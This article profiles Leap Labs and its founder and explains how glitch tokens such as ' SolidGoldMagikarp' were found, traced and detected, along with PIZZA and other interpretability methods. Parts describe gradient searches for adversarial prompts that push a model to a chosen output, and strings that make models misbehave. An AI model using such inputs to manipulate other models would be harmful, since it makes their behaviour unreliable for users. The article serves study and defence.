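# Leap Labs: Its Blog, Glitch Tokens and Interpretability Research

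## Leap Labs, its founder and its blog

Leap Labs, short for Leap Laboratories, is a startup that works on interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and why it gives the outputs it does. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until its outputs fit the training examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so researchers try to recover them. Jessica Rumbelow and Jugal Patel founded the company in early 2023, according to Live Forever Club's *Jessica Rumbelow*, a profile last updated in May 2025. The company first built tools for inspecting other people's models and later turned to science with its Discovery Engine, which trains models on research data and extracts the patterns they learn.

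Rumbelow's best-known result slightly predates the company. In January 2023 she and Matthew Watkins were studying "glitch tokens", odd strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" that made OpenAI's language models behave erratically. They did that work at SERI-MATS (now MATS), a training programme in which newcomers to AI safety pursue their own research under a mentor. According to The Org's *Jugal Patel*, Patel became chief operating officer in March 2023.

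### From biopsies to a startup

According to The Org's *Jessica Rumbelow*, Rumbelow has worked as a web developer, a creative director and a freelance artist, and she spent three years as a research scientist at the University of St Andrews. There she applied deep learning to digital pathology, the study of tissue slides by computer, while writing a doctoral thesis on model-agnostic interpretability methods, which make few or no assumptions about a model's internal design. The thesis, *Model agnostic interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2024), introduced several such methods. Of these, Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe) recurs in the company's later work. It blanks out large regions of an input, measures how much the output changes, and subdivides only the regions that mattered. She says it needs a twentieth of the computation of comparable methods. The university awarded the degree in December 2024,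 well after the company's founding, and its research portal lists the thesis as Cooper (2024), under the name on her earlier papers.

Live Forever Club traces the company to this period. It says Rumbelow built networks that outperformed human pathologists, set out to learn how they did it, and realised that networks often find meaningful patterns people are unaware of. In her 2025 essay *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence*, she asks whether a network that diagnoses cancer better than people do is merely more consistent than a pathologist or knows "something that we don't know".

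The published case behind the question is *Lymphocyte Classification from Hoechst Stained Slides with Deep Learning*, in which Cooper, Um and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise T lymphocytes, immune cells whose presence in a tumour helps doctors predict how a patient will fare. Laboratories usually find these cells by tagging a protein, CD3, with fluorescent antibodies. Staining a slide with several such tags takes about nine hours and uses more than $70 of reagents. Hoechst, a dye that binds to DNA, takes ten minutes and costs pennies, but pathologists do not normally use it to find T lymphocytes because it does not bind to CD3. The team imaged thirty biopsy slides both ways, used the fluorescent images to label each cell, and then gave the network only the Hoechst images. The training slides came from lung and colon cancers. On ten slides of kidney cancer from new patients,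 the network classified 80.5% of about 690,000 cells correctly, where guessing would have scored 50%.

Since the cheap stain does carry the information, the team looked for where in the cell it lies. Simple measurements of each cell (area, length, roundness) did no better than chance. When the team retrained the network on images at half the magnification, performance fell sharply, which suggested that the network relied on fine detail. HiPe's maps highlighted small spots inside the nucleus rather than the cell's outline. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the network was using the texture of the chromatin, the packed DNA. These checks agree, but the maps only show where the signal is, and the team did not identify which texture marks a T cell.

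The team did not test any pathologist on the same cells, so none of this shows a network outperforming a pathologist, though Live Forever Club may have other networks in mind. The 80% comes from a test set with equal numbers of the two kinds of cell, whereas only about one cell in seven on the slides expressed CD3. If the error rates were the same on the slides, roughly three in five of the cells the network flagged would be false positives.

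Rumbelow joined MATS while at St Andrews. MATS's *Jessica Rumbelow* lists her in the Autumn 2022 cohort and mentions a poster on HiPe that tied for first place at a 2022 workshop on trustworthy AI.

### The launch post and the capabilities objection

Rumbelow announced the company in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Leap Labs planned to build a "universal interpretability engine". A user would give it a trained model, ideally with all or a representative part of the training data, and get back a readable explanation of what the model has learned.

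The post set out two research principles. The first was that results should be reproducible and general. A method should give consistent outputs whatever random numbers it starts from, and should assume as little as possible about the model's architecture or the type of data, so that it still works on next year's models. The second was that every setting of a method should have a theoretical reason rather than rest on heuristics. Rumbelow said it was especially bad to adjust a method until its output looks sensible to a human.

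The company's first release was narrower than the plan and did not quite keep to the second principle. The documentation for its Python package, leap-ie, covers only image classifiers. For each class, the package generates a "prototype", an input that maximises the model's probability for that class. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) describes the method. One important setting controls how strongly the package penalises fine-grained noise. Leap Labs tells users that the right value depends on the architecture and is hard to predict. It advises them to start at zero, raise the value gradually, and lower it again if the prototypes come out blurry, which is tuning by eye or close to it.

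Rumbelow planned a for-profit company, incorporated in the United States, that would grow quickly and create jobs for alignment researchers. She expected governments to start auditing powerful models and wanted the audits to be based on the company's methods. She hoped eventually to put a safety-focused interpretability system in the pipeline of every leading AI lab. To make money, she said, the company would probably sell access to the engine through an API (an interface that lets other programs use it), with free or subsidised access for some researchers. Alternatively, it might release the code openly and charge for a hosted version.

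Readers were mostly welcoming, but two worried that understanding a model better also helps people build a better one. One commenter thought the company's principles could easily justify work that looks like safety research but in fact advances capabilities, and asked what processes would prevent that. Rumbelow acknowledged the risk but expected any gains to be small and specific to one model, such as finding that it is biased in a certain domain and needs more varied data, rather than a trick that improves all models of a kind. She named no process, and wrote that she was thinking about the matter and would welcome input.

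The other commenter objected to the launch post's stated aim of speeding up "potentially transformative narrow domain systems" for science. The commenter argued that basic insights into deep learning serve capabilities as much as safety, with very large possible effects in either direction, and saw the aim as possible "safety washing". They said the same of a good deal of alignment research, including some of their own. They also knew of hardly any case in which interpretability had yielded useful knowledge about the world. Rumbelow replied that the objection would hold if the company were building state-of-the-art general systems to study them, but it meant to work with narrow ones. She linked three examples of discovery, including her own lymphocyte paper, and asked whether the commenter was worried about risk from narrow systems of that kind. The commenter said no, but was perhaps worried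 about the methods that work on them.

The reply about narrow systems does not settle the disagreement in that last exchange. Rumbelow can choose which models her company applies a method to, but once she publishes the method, she cannot control where others apply it. A model-agnostic method is especially easy to apply elsewhere because it is designed to work on different kinds of models. The company's own research has also gone beyond narrow systems. PIZZA, a tool that scores how much each part of a prompt contributed to a model's answer, and Exemplar Partitioning, which sorts a model's internal states into regions, both deal with general language models. Neither side has presented evidence on how much PIZZA or Exemplar Partitioning has helped anyone build stronger models.

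### What the company sells now

By 2025 Leap Labs had changed its pitch. In an undated entry for a startup contest, AI Conference's *Jugal Patel*, the company offers to find discoveries that scientists have missed in their own data. It claims two novel discoveries, eleven ongoing collaborations and negotiations for a first industrial pilot, and it names agricultural biology and materials science as its first markets. Besides the two founders, the entry lists Robbie McCorkell as chief technology officer and Zohreh Shams as chief science officer. MATS describes the company as venture-funded.

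The product is Disco, a paid service built on the same approach as the Discovery Engine. In 2023 Rumbelow had in mind customers with a model to explain, but a Disco customer brings a table of data and names the column of interest, and the company trains the model. Analyses are free if the customer lets the company publish the results, while private ones cost credits. Two undated versions of the documentation give different prices for a credit. The version on the Python package index lists a credit at $0.10 and gives a sample estimate of $5.50 for a private run on a table of 10.5 megabytes and 25 columns. A software directory's copy of Leap Laboratories' *Disco* lists a credit at $1 and gives an estimate of $21 for a table of the same size.

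### The blog and the LessWrong posts

The company's writing is spread over its own blog, LessWrong and a series of papers, which overlap less than one might expect. Rumbelow posts on LessWrong as jessica mary. She and Watkins open the first two glitch-token posts by crediting the work to SERI-MATS. The 2025 essay on scientific discovery, by contrast, opens with a note that it comes from the Leap Labs blog. The glitch-token findings therefore belong to Rumbelow and Watkins rather than to the company.

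| Date | Post | Kind | Where it appeared, and credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Three "SolidGoldMagikarp" posts | Research findings | LessWrong; the first two credit SERI-MATS |
| 2023 | "Introducing Leap Labs" | Launch announcement | LessWrong |
| Between the launch and May 2025 | "Why did ChatGPT say that?", on PIZZA | Tool release with worked examples | LessWrong; credits the company's research and engineering team |
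| Undated | Posts on plant biology and on meteorology | Reports of discoveries | Leap Labs blog |
| May 2025 | *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence* | Essay, from a talk | Leap Labs blog and LessWrong |
| 2026 | An introduction to Exemplar Partitioning | Research method | LessWrong |

Most of the technical detail is in the papers. *Prototype Generation* appeared in September 2023, followed by a white paper, *The Discovery Engine*. *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025) then compared the engine with earlier scientific studies; its nine authors all give Leap Laboratories in London as their address. Rumbelow also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. The newest paper is *Exemplar Partitioning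 for Mechanistic Interpretability*, from May 2026. In late 2026 the company has a commercial product for scientific data, while its founder's latest research has returned to the inner workings of language models.

### Tokens, embeddings and activations

Understanding that research, particularly the work on glitch tokens, requires knowing how a language model turns text into numbers. The model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or symbols. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list that developers build before they train the model.

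The usual recipe is byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters (strictly, bytes) and repeatedly merges whichever neighbouring pair occurs most often in a sample of text. Take a tiny sample with "map" five times, "maps" three times, "tap" four times and "taps" once. The letters "a" and "p" stand next to each other in all thirteen words, so they merge first:

| Step | Most frequent pair | Runner-up | New token |
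|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + p (13 times) | m + a (8) | ap |
| 2 | m + ap (8) | t + ap (5) | map |
| 3 | t + ap (5) | map + s (3) | tap |

If the developer stops here, the list holds the five letters and the three new tokens. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them. "Taps" becomes "tap" and "s", and "apt", which never occurred in the sample, becomes "ap" and "t". OpenAI's GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, made from 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one marker for the end of a text.

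A string gets onto the list based only on how often it appears in the sample. If the sample includes a web page that repeats one username thousands of times, the username can become a single token, although it means nothing to most readers. The sample may also differ from the text on which developers later train the model, so a token can be common in the sample and almost absent from the training text.

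The model represents each token on the list by a vector of numbers called an embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an embedding has 768 numbers, so the table of embeddings has 50,257 rows and 768 columns, and the model reads a token by looking up its row. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. Embeddings can be treated as points in a space, with measurable distances between them, and training tends to place tokens used in similar ways near one another.

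The centroid of a set of such points is their average position. For $n$ vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ it is

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i .$$

If each vector had only two numbers, the points (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 0) would have their centroid at (3, 2), though there may be no token at that point. A centroid is still a useful summary of a cluster of related tokens, and Rumbelow started from centroids when she searched for inputs that would make a model produce a chosen word.

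An embedding is the same wherever its token appears. "Bank" has one row in the table, whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. The model's layers then work on the vectors in turn, mixing in information from the earlier tokens, and the vectors that they compute along the way are activations. After a few layers the activation at "bank" differs between the two sentences. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers, so a prompt of ten tokens yields 120 activations of 768 numbers each, if one takes a single vector per token from every layer. From the activation at the last position the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token on its list and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

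$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

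## Glitch tokens: how they were found and what causes them

Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens by accident. In January 2023 they were developing prompt generation, a method that searches for the input most likely to produce a chosen output. The method works only if related tokens have similar embeddings. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), the first of three posts, describes what happened when they checked this.

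### Strange strings at the cluster centres

They ran k-means clustering on the embeddings. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres at random, assigns each token to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Many of the clusters made sense and came out much the same from different random starts. The pair then looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre, which should have been a typical member. Instead, the same few odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (the leading spaces are part of the tokens). These tokens rarely belonged to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to.

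This happens easily in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's token list, tokens lie on average 1.003 from the centroid of the whole list, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies only 0.063 from it. If a cluster's own centroid is 0.5 from the overall centroid, and the cluster's members scatter in directions unrelated to that offset, then by the Pythagorean theorem they lie about $\sqrt{1.003^2 - 0.5^2} \approx 0.87$ from their own centroid. A token near the overall centroid is only about 0.5 from the cluster's centroid, so it is closer than the members are. The same token can therefore be nearest to dozens of cluster centroids, though it can belong to only one cluster.

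Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed that the odd tokens were those with the shortest vectors, which was wrong. Their second guess was that many of them were the tokens nearest to the centroid of all 50,257. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, confirmed this for GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2 but found the reverse in GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2. Distances are comparable only within a row:

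| Model | Mean distance from centroid | Examples among the nearest | Examples among the farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 3.39 | " externalToEVA" (1.53), " TheNitrome" (1.54) | "SPONSORED" (5.57), "soDeliveryDate" (5.41) |
| GPT2-xl | 1.84 | "'re" (1.10), " It" (1.11) | "rawdownload" (3.34), " RandomRedditor" (3.33) |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | " attRot" (0.062), " SolidGoldMagikarp" (0.063) | "gif" (1.23), "kids" (1.20) |

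GPT2-small has exceptions too. "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity" and "natureconservancy" are on the pair's list of glitch tokens but are among the tokens farthest from the model's centroid. Closeness to the centroid led to the discovery, but it is not a reliable test for a glitch token.

### Asking GPT-3 to repeat every token

Web searches for the strings turned up little, so the pair asked ChatGPT. When they told it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Three days before the first post, a user in the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) was already using the token to tell OpenAI's models apart, because ChatGPT reliably said "distribute" and an older model said "disperse".

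For systematic tests, the pair switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, because it let them set the temperature. Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every token's score before the model turns the scores into probabilities. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, so the same prompt should always give the same output. The pair wrote twelve versions of the request "Please can you repeat back the string … to me?" and put the odd tokens into them.

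The model often evaded the request ("I can't hear you") or substituted another word. Some replies were rude, such as "You're a jerk" for "StreamerBot" and "You are a banana" for " guiActiveUn". The model also spelled out words unrelated to the string. The pair estimated that about 15% of many thousands of completions contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that the models can repeat without trouble. The pair had no explanation for this.

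To find more glitch tokens, the researchers put all 50,257 tokens into "please repeat" prompts at temperature 0 and discarded every token that the model repeated, ignoring differences such as capital letters. A few thousand remained. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of fifty, asked it to copy each list, and removed the tokens it copied correctly, which left 374. They sorted these by hand into about 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. The confused ones are mostly pieces of familiar words that seldom stand alone. For example, ChatGPT turned "bsite" into "website" and "ysics" into "physics".

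The count of 374 is fairly reliable because those tokens failed with two different models. The count of 133 is less reliable because the pair called their definition "somewhat fuzzy", they later lengthened the list to 141, and two tokens, " Leilan" and "aterasu", appear in both groups.

Outputs varied even at temperature 0. The same prompt produced "You are a banana" and "You are not a robot" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that tiny rounding errors in the computation caused this. If a glitch token gives several continuations almost the same score, a tiny error determines which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer follows from it. One commenter reported that probabilities in OpenAI's models also shifted by around 1% between identical calls with ordinary prompts, which would mean that the variation is always present and glitch tokens only make it visible.

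### Do other models fail on the same tokens?

GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, so a failure to repeat a string when asked would prove little about them. The pair instead used a three-shot prompt containing three examples of a string followed by its copy, then the string under test. They tested 85 glitch tokens and, for comparison, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

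| Model | Glitch tokens repeated | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The pair had chosen the tokens for their effect on GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but three other models also failed on many of them. All these models share the same token list, which suggests that the list, rather than a quirk of one model, causes the failures. The result for GPT-J is the most striking because the model made no mistakes on ordinary strings.

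However, the tokenizer cuts each nonsense comparison string into several short, common tokens, so the test does not show how the models handle a single token that is unusual but well trained. *Anomalous tokens might disproportionately affect complex language tasks*, a student project from July 2023, came closer by comparing glitch tokens with other tokens drawn at random. Over 1,000 trials, when told to repeat a token, GPT2-small did so 16% of the time for glitch tokens and 34% for the others. The student also concluded that glitch tokens do more harm on complex tasks than on simple ones, but withdrew the claim after finding that the "simple" test contained no glitch tokens.

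Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that closeness to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat. Consistent with this, GPT2-xl, where the tokens lie far from the centroid, was best at repeating them. This is weak evidence at most, because only three models were compared and they also differ in size and training.

### Where the strings came from

In the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the cause was a difference between the text sample used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. These strings were common in the tokenizer's sample, but if OpenAI left the pages they came from out of the training text, the model never learned what to do with their tokens.

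" SolidGoldMagikarp" is a Reddit username. Its owner took part in r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards together by posting one number per comment. The forum's "Hall of Counters" leaderboard lists its most prolific members. Watkins and Rumbelow (2023) traced the strings in *SolidGoldMagikarp III* and reported that several other glitch tokens are names from the same leaderboard, including " TheNitromeFan", " Adinida" and " Smartstocks". Willison reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that the token " davidjl" is the start of davidjl123, who topped the leaderboard with 163,477 posts. Pages consisting mostly of numbers and usernames are obvious candidates for removal from training data.

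Other glitch tokens come from the code of online shops ("inventoryQuantity"), Minecraft logs, and files of the game Kerbal Space Program, which accounts for ten of them. A group of dragon-themed tokens comes from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. The group includes the Japanese for "thirty-one", apparently because the game once had a dungeon sponsored by the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins, which advertises 31 flavours.

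Some glitch tokens are by-products of byte-pair encoding, which keeps the intermediate pieces of a long token in the vocabulary. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is number 42,090, so the first was probably a step towards the second. Once the longer token exists, the tokenizer uses it wherever the full name occurs, so the shorter one hardly ever appears. The third post could not explain " practition", but it fits this pattern as a leftover of "practitioner". In September 2024, *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* named such leftovers "BPE subtoken artifacts". It examined every token in the third post and identified a source for nearly all of them.

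Nobody outside OpenAI can check the explanation directly, because the company never released the text it used for the tokenizer or the model, but there is good indirect evidence for it. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, 99 of the tokens never occur, and others such as " petertodd" are extremely rare. One reader's experiment also suggests that the token, rather than the letters, causes the failure. ChatGPT failed to repeat "rawdownload" in quotation marks but could repeat it without them. The string is a single glitch token when it directly follows a quotation mark, but after a space the tokenizer splits it into " raw" and "download", which are both ordinary tokens.

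The evidence nevertheless suggests that models saw these tokens rarely in training, rather than never. At first, ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and a commenter suggested that it had learned to associate the counters' names with numbers. When another commenter asked a GPT-3 model for words associated with " gmaxwell", the handle of a Bitcoin developer, the list began with "Cryptocurrency, Blockchain, Bitcoin". The model is unlikely to have made that link if the token had been absent from its training.

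### Why a model cannot say the token

A long comment under the first post, apparently by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, extended the explanation. The commenter mentions having trained "interpretability friendly models", as Nanda did, and McCormick (2025) credits a notebook of Nanda's with a closely related observation about GPT-2.

The comment starts with the two tables of vectors that a language model needs. The input table holds the embeddings, and the output table holds a vector $u_i$ for each token. The token's score is the dot product of $u_i$ with the model's final activation $h$, so $z_i = u_i \cdot h$. GPT-2 uses one table for both (its embeddings are "tied"). GPT-J has separate tables, and so does GPT-3, according to someone who worked on it.

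Training treats a token that never occurs very differently in the two tables. The model never looks up its row in the input table, so the row stays close to its random starting values. In the output table every training step affects it, because the model computes a score for every token each time. With the standard training loss $L$ and a step of size $\eta$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i , \qquad u_i \leftarrow u_i - \eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,h ,$$

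where $y_i$ is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. For a token that never comes next, $y_i$ is always 0, so each step pushes its score down. When a user puts such a token in a prompt, a model with separate tables therefore receives a more or less random vector, and it has also learned never to produce the token as output. In GPT-2, where the tables are one, the push on the output side also determines the input vector. McCormick reports what one would then expect: GPT-2's built-in bias is most negative for very rare tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp".

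The commenter concluded that the clustering was an artefact of GPT-2's shared table and would not carry over to GPT-3. Nobody could test the prediction about GPT-3 because its embeddings are not public. GPT-J casts doubt on the shared table as the cause, since it has separate tables and its glitch tokens cluster even more tightly around the centroid than GPT2-small's. GPT2-small and GPT-J also scored almost the same at repeating the tokens, so sharing a table does not determine whether a model can repeat them.

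Position can matter in another way. Suppose a token's output vector lies inside the cloud of the others, so that it is a weighted average of them, $u = \sum_j \lambda_j u_j$, with positive weights that add up to 1. Then for any activation $h$

$$u \cdot h = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(u_j \cdot h) \le \max_j\,(u_j \cdot h) .$$

Unless the model adds a separate bias to the scores, the token's score can never exceed the highest of the others, so at temperature 0 no prompt can make the model choose it. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* tested this in February 2023 by having a GPT model predict the next token from three million random internal states. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 were never predicted, including 85 of the 133 "truly weird" ones (64%, compared with less than 1% of the rest). With random vectors in place of the embeddings, every token was predicted at least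 16 times.

This is the best evidence for a specific mechanism, although real activations are not random and 48 weird tokens did come out. The mechanism also fits GPT2-xl, where the glitch tokens lie at the edge of the cloud and the model could repeat half of them. But it would explain only why a model fails to say the token. Explaining the insults and bananas also requires the other cause, an input vector that the model has not learned to use.

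### Was it only hubness?

Some readers thought the finding was nothing new. One did not understand the fuss and quoted a colleague who attributed it to "hubness", the tendency in data with many dimensions for a few points, called hubs, to be near neighbours of a very large number of others. Researchers in music retrieval had run into this years earlier, when their system kept returning the same Joni Mitchell song for unrelated queries. A commenter on the second post also identified the finding as hubness, in a friendlier tone, and Rumbelow and Watkins added this to the post. They had already noticed that the glitch tokens were among the nearest neighbours of almost any token they tried.

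Hubness explains the researchers' first observation, that the same strings appeared beside many different clusters. It doesn't explain why the hubs were usernames and shop code, or why ChatGPT couldn't repeat them. Explaining that requires the mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model.

Defenders of the work mostly granted that the cause was mundane. One of them, whom others in the thread identify as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, praised the pair for looking for ways to break a model and then investigating the anomaly in its internals, and offered to help them find funding. A later reviewer on LessWrong called the tokens a good demonstration of how alien a language model can look on inputs unlike its training data. The reviewer added that the behaviour seems unsurprising only once one knows the mechanism, and asked what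 else might look bizarre beforehand and obvious afterwards. That argument supports testing models on unusual inputs, but no one in the exchange showed that glitch tokens themselves are a serious danger.

### Finding glitch tokens in later models

The models no longer behave as the posts describe. On 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins noted that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, though the older GPT-3 models were still affected. The underlying problem remained after the patch. Willison noted that in June 2023 GPT-4 still read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL".

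Researchers have since automated the search. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo began with the model's weights, which take much less computation to inspect than its answers. In models with separate tables, they looked for unusually short input vectors. In models with a shared table, they looked for vectors close to those of tokens known to be unused. They then checked the candidates by asking the model to repeat them. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a model's tokens were severely under-trained. Their method needs different signals for the two kinds of model, which supports the distinction in the comment on the first post.

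Li and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, judged tokens by the model's behaviour instead. They examined 182,517 tokens across seven models and counted 7,895 glitch tokens, or 4.3%. This share is higher than Land and Bartolo's, but the results don't necessarily conflict, since a model can mishandle a token that was not severely under-trained, much as ChatGPT did with "bsite".

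Two other detectors measure what the model does while it processes a token. GlitchProber (2024) records attention patterns and activations for a sample of tokens, then trains a classifier on them to screen the rest. On five open models it reached an average F1 score of 0.86, a measure that counts both missed glitch tokens and false alarms. It also repaired about half of the failures by correcting the activations. GlitchMiner (2024) searches for tokens that make the model's next-token prediction most uncertain, as measured by the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. Its success supports Rumbelow and Watkins's guess that uncertainty caused the unstable outputs at temperature 0.

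Glitch tokens also occur with newer tokenizers. In January 2025, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) drew attention to a study of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose token list has about 128,000 entries. The test was again to ask the models to repeat a string, and they variously took " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. In September 2025, an analysis of GPT-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, found about 936 tokens with very short embedding vectors. The proposed explanation was that these tokens had never occurred in training and that weight decay, a routine that steadily shrinks a model's numbers, had shrunk their vectors. One reader objected that developers normally exempt embeddings from weight decay. The short vectors are a good reason to suspect those 936 tokens, but only a repetition test would show how many of them the models mishandle.

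## Three methods for explaining language models

Rumbelow has worked on three methods for explaining language models. The first was prompt generation, the project that led to the glitch tokens. PIZZA and Exemplar Partitioning came later.

### Prompt generation

The idea of searching for an input that produces a chosen output came from work on image classifiers. A researcher can start from a random image and use gradient descent to raise the classifier's confidence in a label such as "goldfish" as high as possible. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each pixel value slightly in whichever direction increases that confidence. If the finished image shows only water, the classifier has learned to recognise the places where goldfish live, and it needs more varied training pictures. Rumbelow and Watkins wanted the same check for language models. They also hoped to use the method to draw out a model's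 knowledge, produce adversarial inputs and automate the search for good prompts.

Gradient descent needs numbers that it can change slightly, and a token cannot change slightly. The method therefore adjusts embeddings. In a comment, Rumbelow gave the recipe: start from cluster centroids or from points near the target, hold each vector at length 1, and penalise distance from the nearest real token. For a target token $t$, input vectors $e_1, \dots, e_m$ and real token embeddings $v_j$, the search roughly minimises

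$$-\log p(t \mid e_1, \dots, e_m) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_j \lVert e_i - v_j \rVert ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the search could end in the space between tokens, at vectors that no text can produce.

One reader of the 2023 post built a variant of the method that could change only a fraction of the tokens in a paragraph about COVID. A few changes gave " 74" a probability above 99.5% as the next token. But the altered paragraph already contained "74", and the task became much harder when the reader penalised repetition. The search may therefore exploit a tendency such as copying and reveal little about what the model has learned. The reader also doubted that such attacks were new, citing Universal Adversarial Triggers, a 2019 method that used gradients to find short strings of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output. Rumbelow and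 Watkins gave suggestive examples but did not test whether the generated prompts show what a model has learned.

### PIZZA: scoring the parts of a prompt

Prompt generation needs a model's gradients, so nobody outside OpenAI can run it on ChatGPT. Rumbelow (2024), in *PIZZA*, announced an open-source library that needs only the model's outputs. For a prompt $x$ with answer $y$, PIZZA removes or replaces part $i$ and measures how much less likely the answer becomes:

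$$s_i = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) .$$

PIZZA can also compare the meaning of the old and new answers. OpenAI does not publish everything the library needs to do this exactly, so PIZZA substitutes GPT-2's tokenizer and embeddings. The pieces of text it removes may therefore differ from the tokens the OpenAI model uses.

Leap Laboratories' announcement, now titled *Why did ChatGPT say that?*, works through a question that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John enters the room, and the model has to say in one word what he thinks is in the box. The label's tokens scored about 0.09 each, while "apple" scored 0.36 and "word", from the instruction to answer in one word, scored 0.31. When the team changed that instruction, the model gave a better answer. Changing the prompt is a good way to check a score, though this was a single case.

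This kind of attribution can miss an instruction that appears twice in a prompt. Deleting either copy may change nothing, so both score low even if the instruction decides the answer. Instructions that the user cannot see also complicate attribution. In one of Rumbelow's examples, a hidden system prompt was responsible for the output and the visible text had lower scores overall, but she was not sure that the hidden prompt explained the lower scores. The team suggested that unusual patterns of scores might expose deception or hidden messages, and left that for others to study.

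Removing every token in turn costs one completion per token, or about three-quarters of that if PIZZA removes whole words. For long prompts the library also offers hierarchical perturbation (HiPe), the method from Rumbelow's doctoral work that starts with large overlapping chunks and splits only the ones that matter. A chunk qualifies if its score reaches the mid-range of the scores so far,

$$s_{\min} + \frac{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}{2} .$$

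In *Believe The HiPe*, Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) preferred the mid-range to the mean because a single very high score raises the mid-range sharply, so the method drops unimportant regions early.

In a simplified case, HiPe splits a 1,024-token prompt into chunks that halve in size at each level and don't overlap. If one token decides the answer, HiPe tests two chunks at each of ten levels, so it needs 20 completions instead of 1,024. If every token matters equally, HiPe can't discard any chunks and needs $2 + 4 + \dots + 1{,}024 = 2{,}046$ completions, about twice as many as the simple approach. With overlapping chunks, Rumbelow put the worst case at four or more completions per token. HiPe can also miss relevant words, because a word that favours the answer and one that opposes it may cancel out within a chunk, which HiPe then discards.

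Users cannot know beforehand how many of their tokens matter, since that is what they are trying to find out. Rumbelow declined to make a general claim about efficiency and asked for someone to run benchmarks. The twentyfold speed-up in the 2021 paper was for images. The idea has some outside support on text, since Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) also use hierarchical attribution in AttriBoT, their system for efficiently estimating the effect of removing each span of a language model's context.

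### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a chatbot why it gave an answer would be easier, but its reply is a new completion, which depends on the new question and need not reflect what caused the original answer. Leap Laboratories gave this as the reason for using attribution. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also describes such self-explanations as unlikely to come from genuine introspection.

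Models' explanations of their own behavior do carry some information, more than one might have guessed in 2024. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict how a model would behave, and explanations from the best-performing models corrected roughly a third of the predictors' wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether a model can edit an input to change its own answer. The edit worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling of model size.

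Hong and Roth (2026) directly compared self-explanations with attribution in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They showed GPT-5-mini a smaller model's answer to one question about a passage and asked it to predict that model's answer to another question about the same passage. They did this with and without an explanation of the first answer, for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

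| Explanation shown | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Reasons the model gave after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

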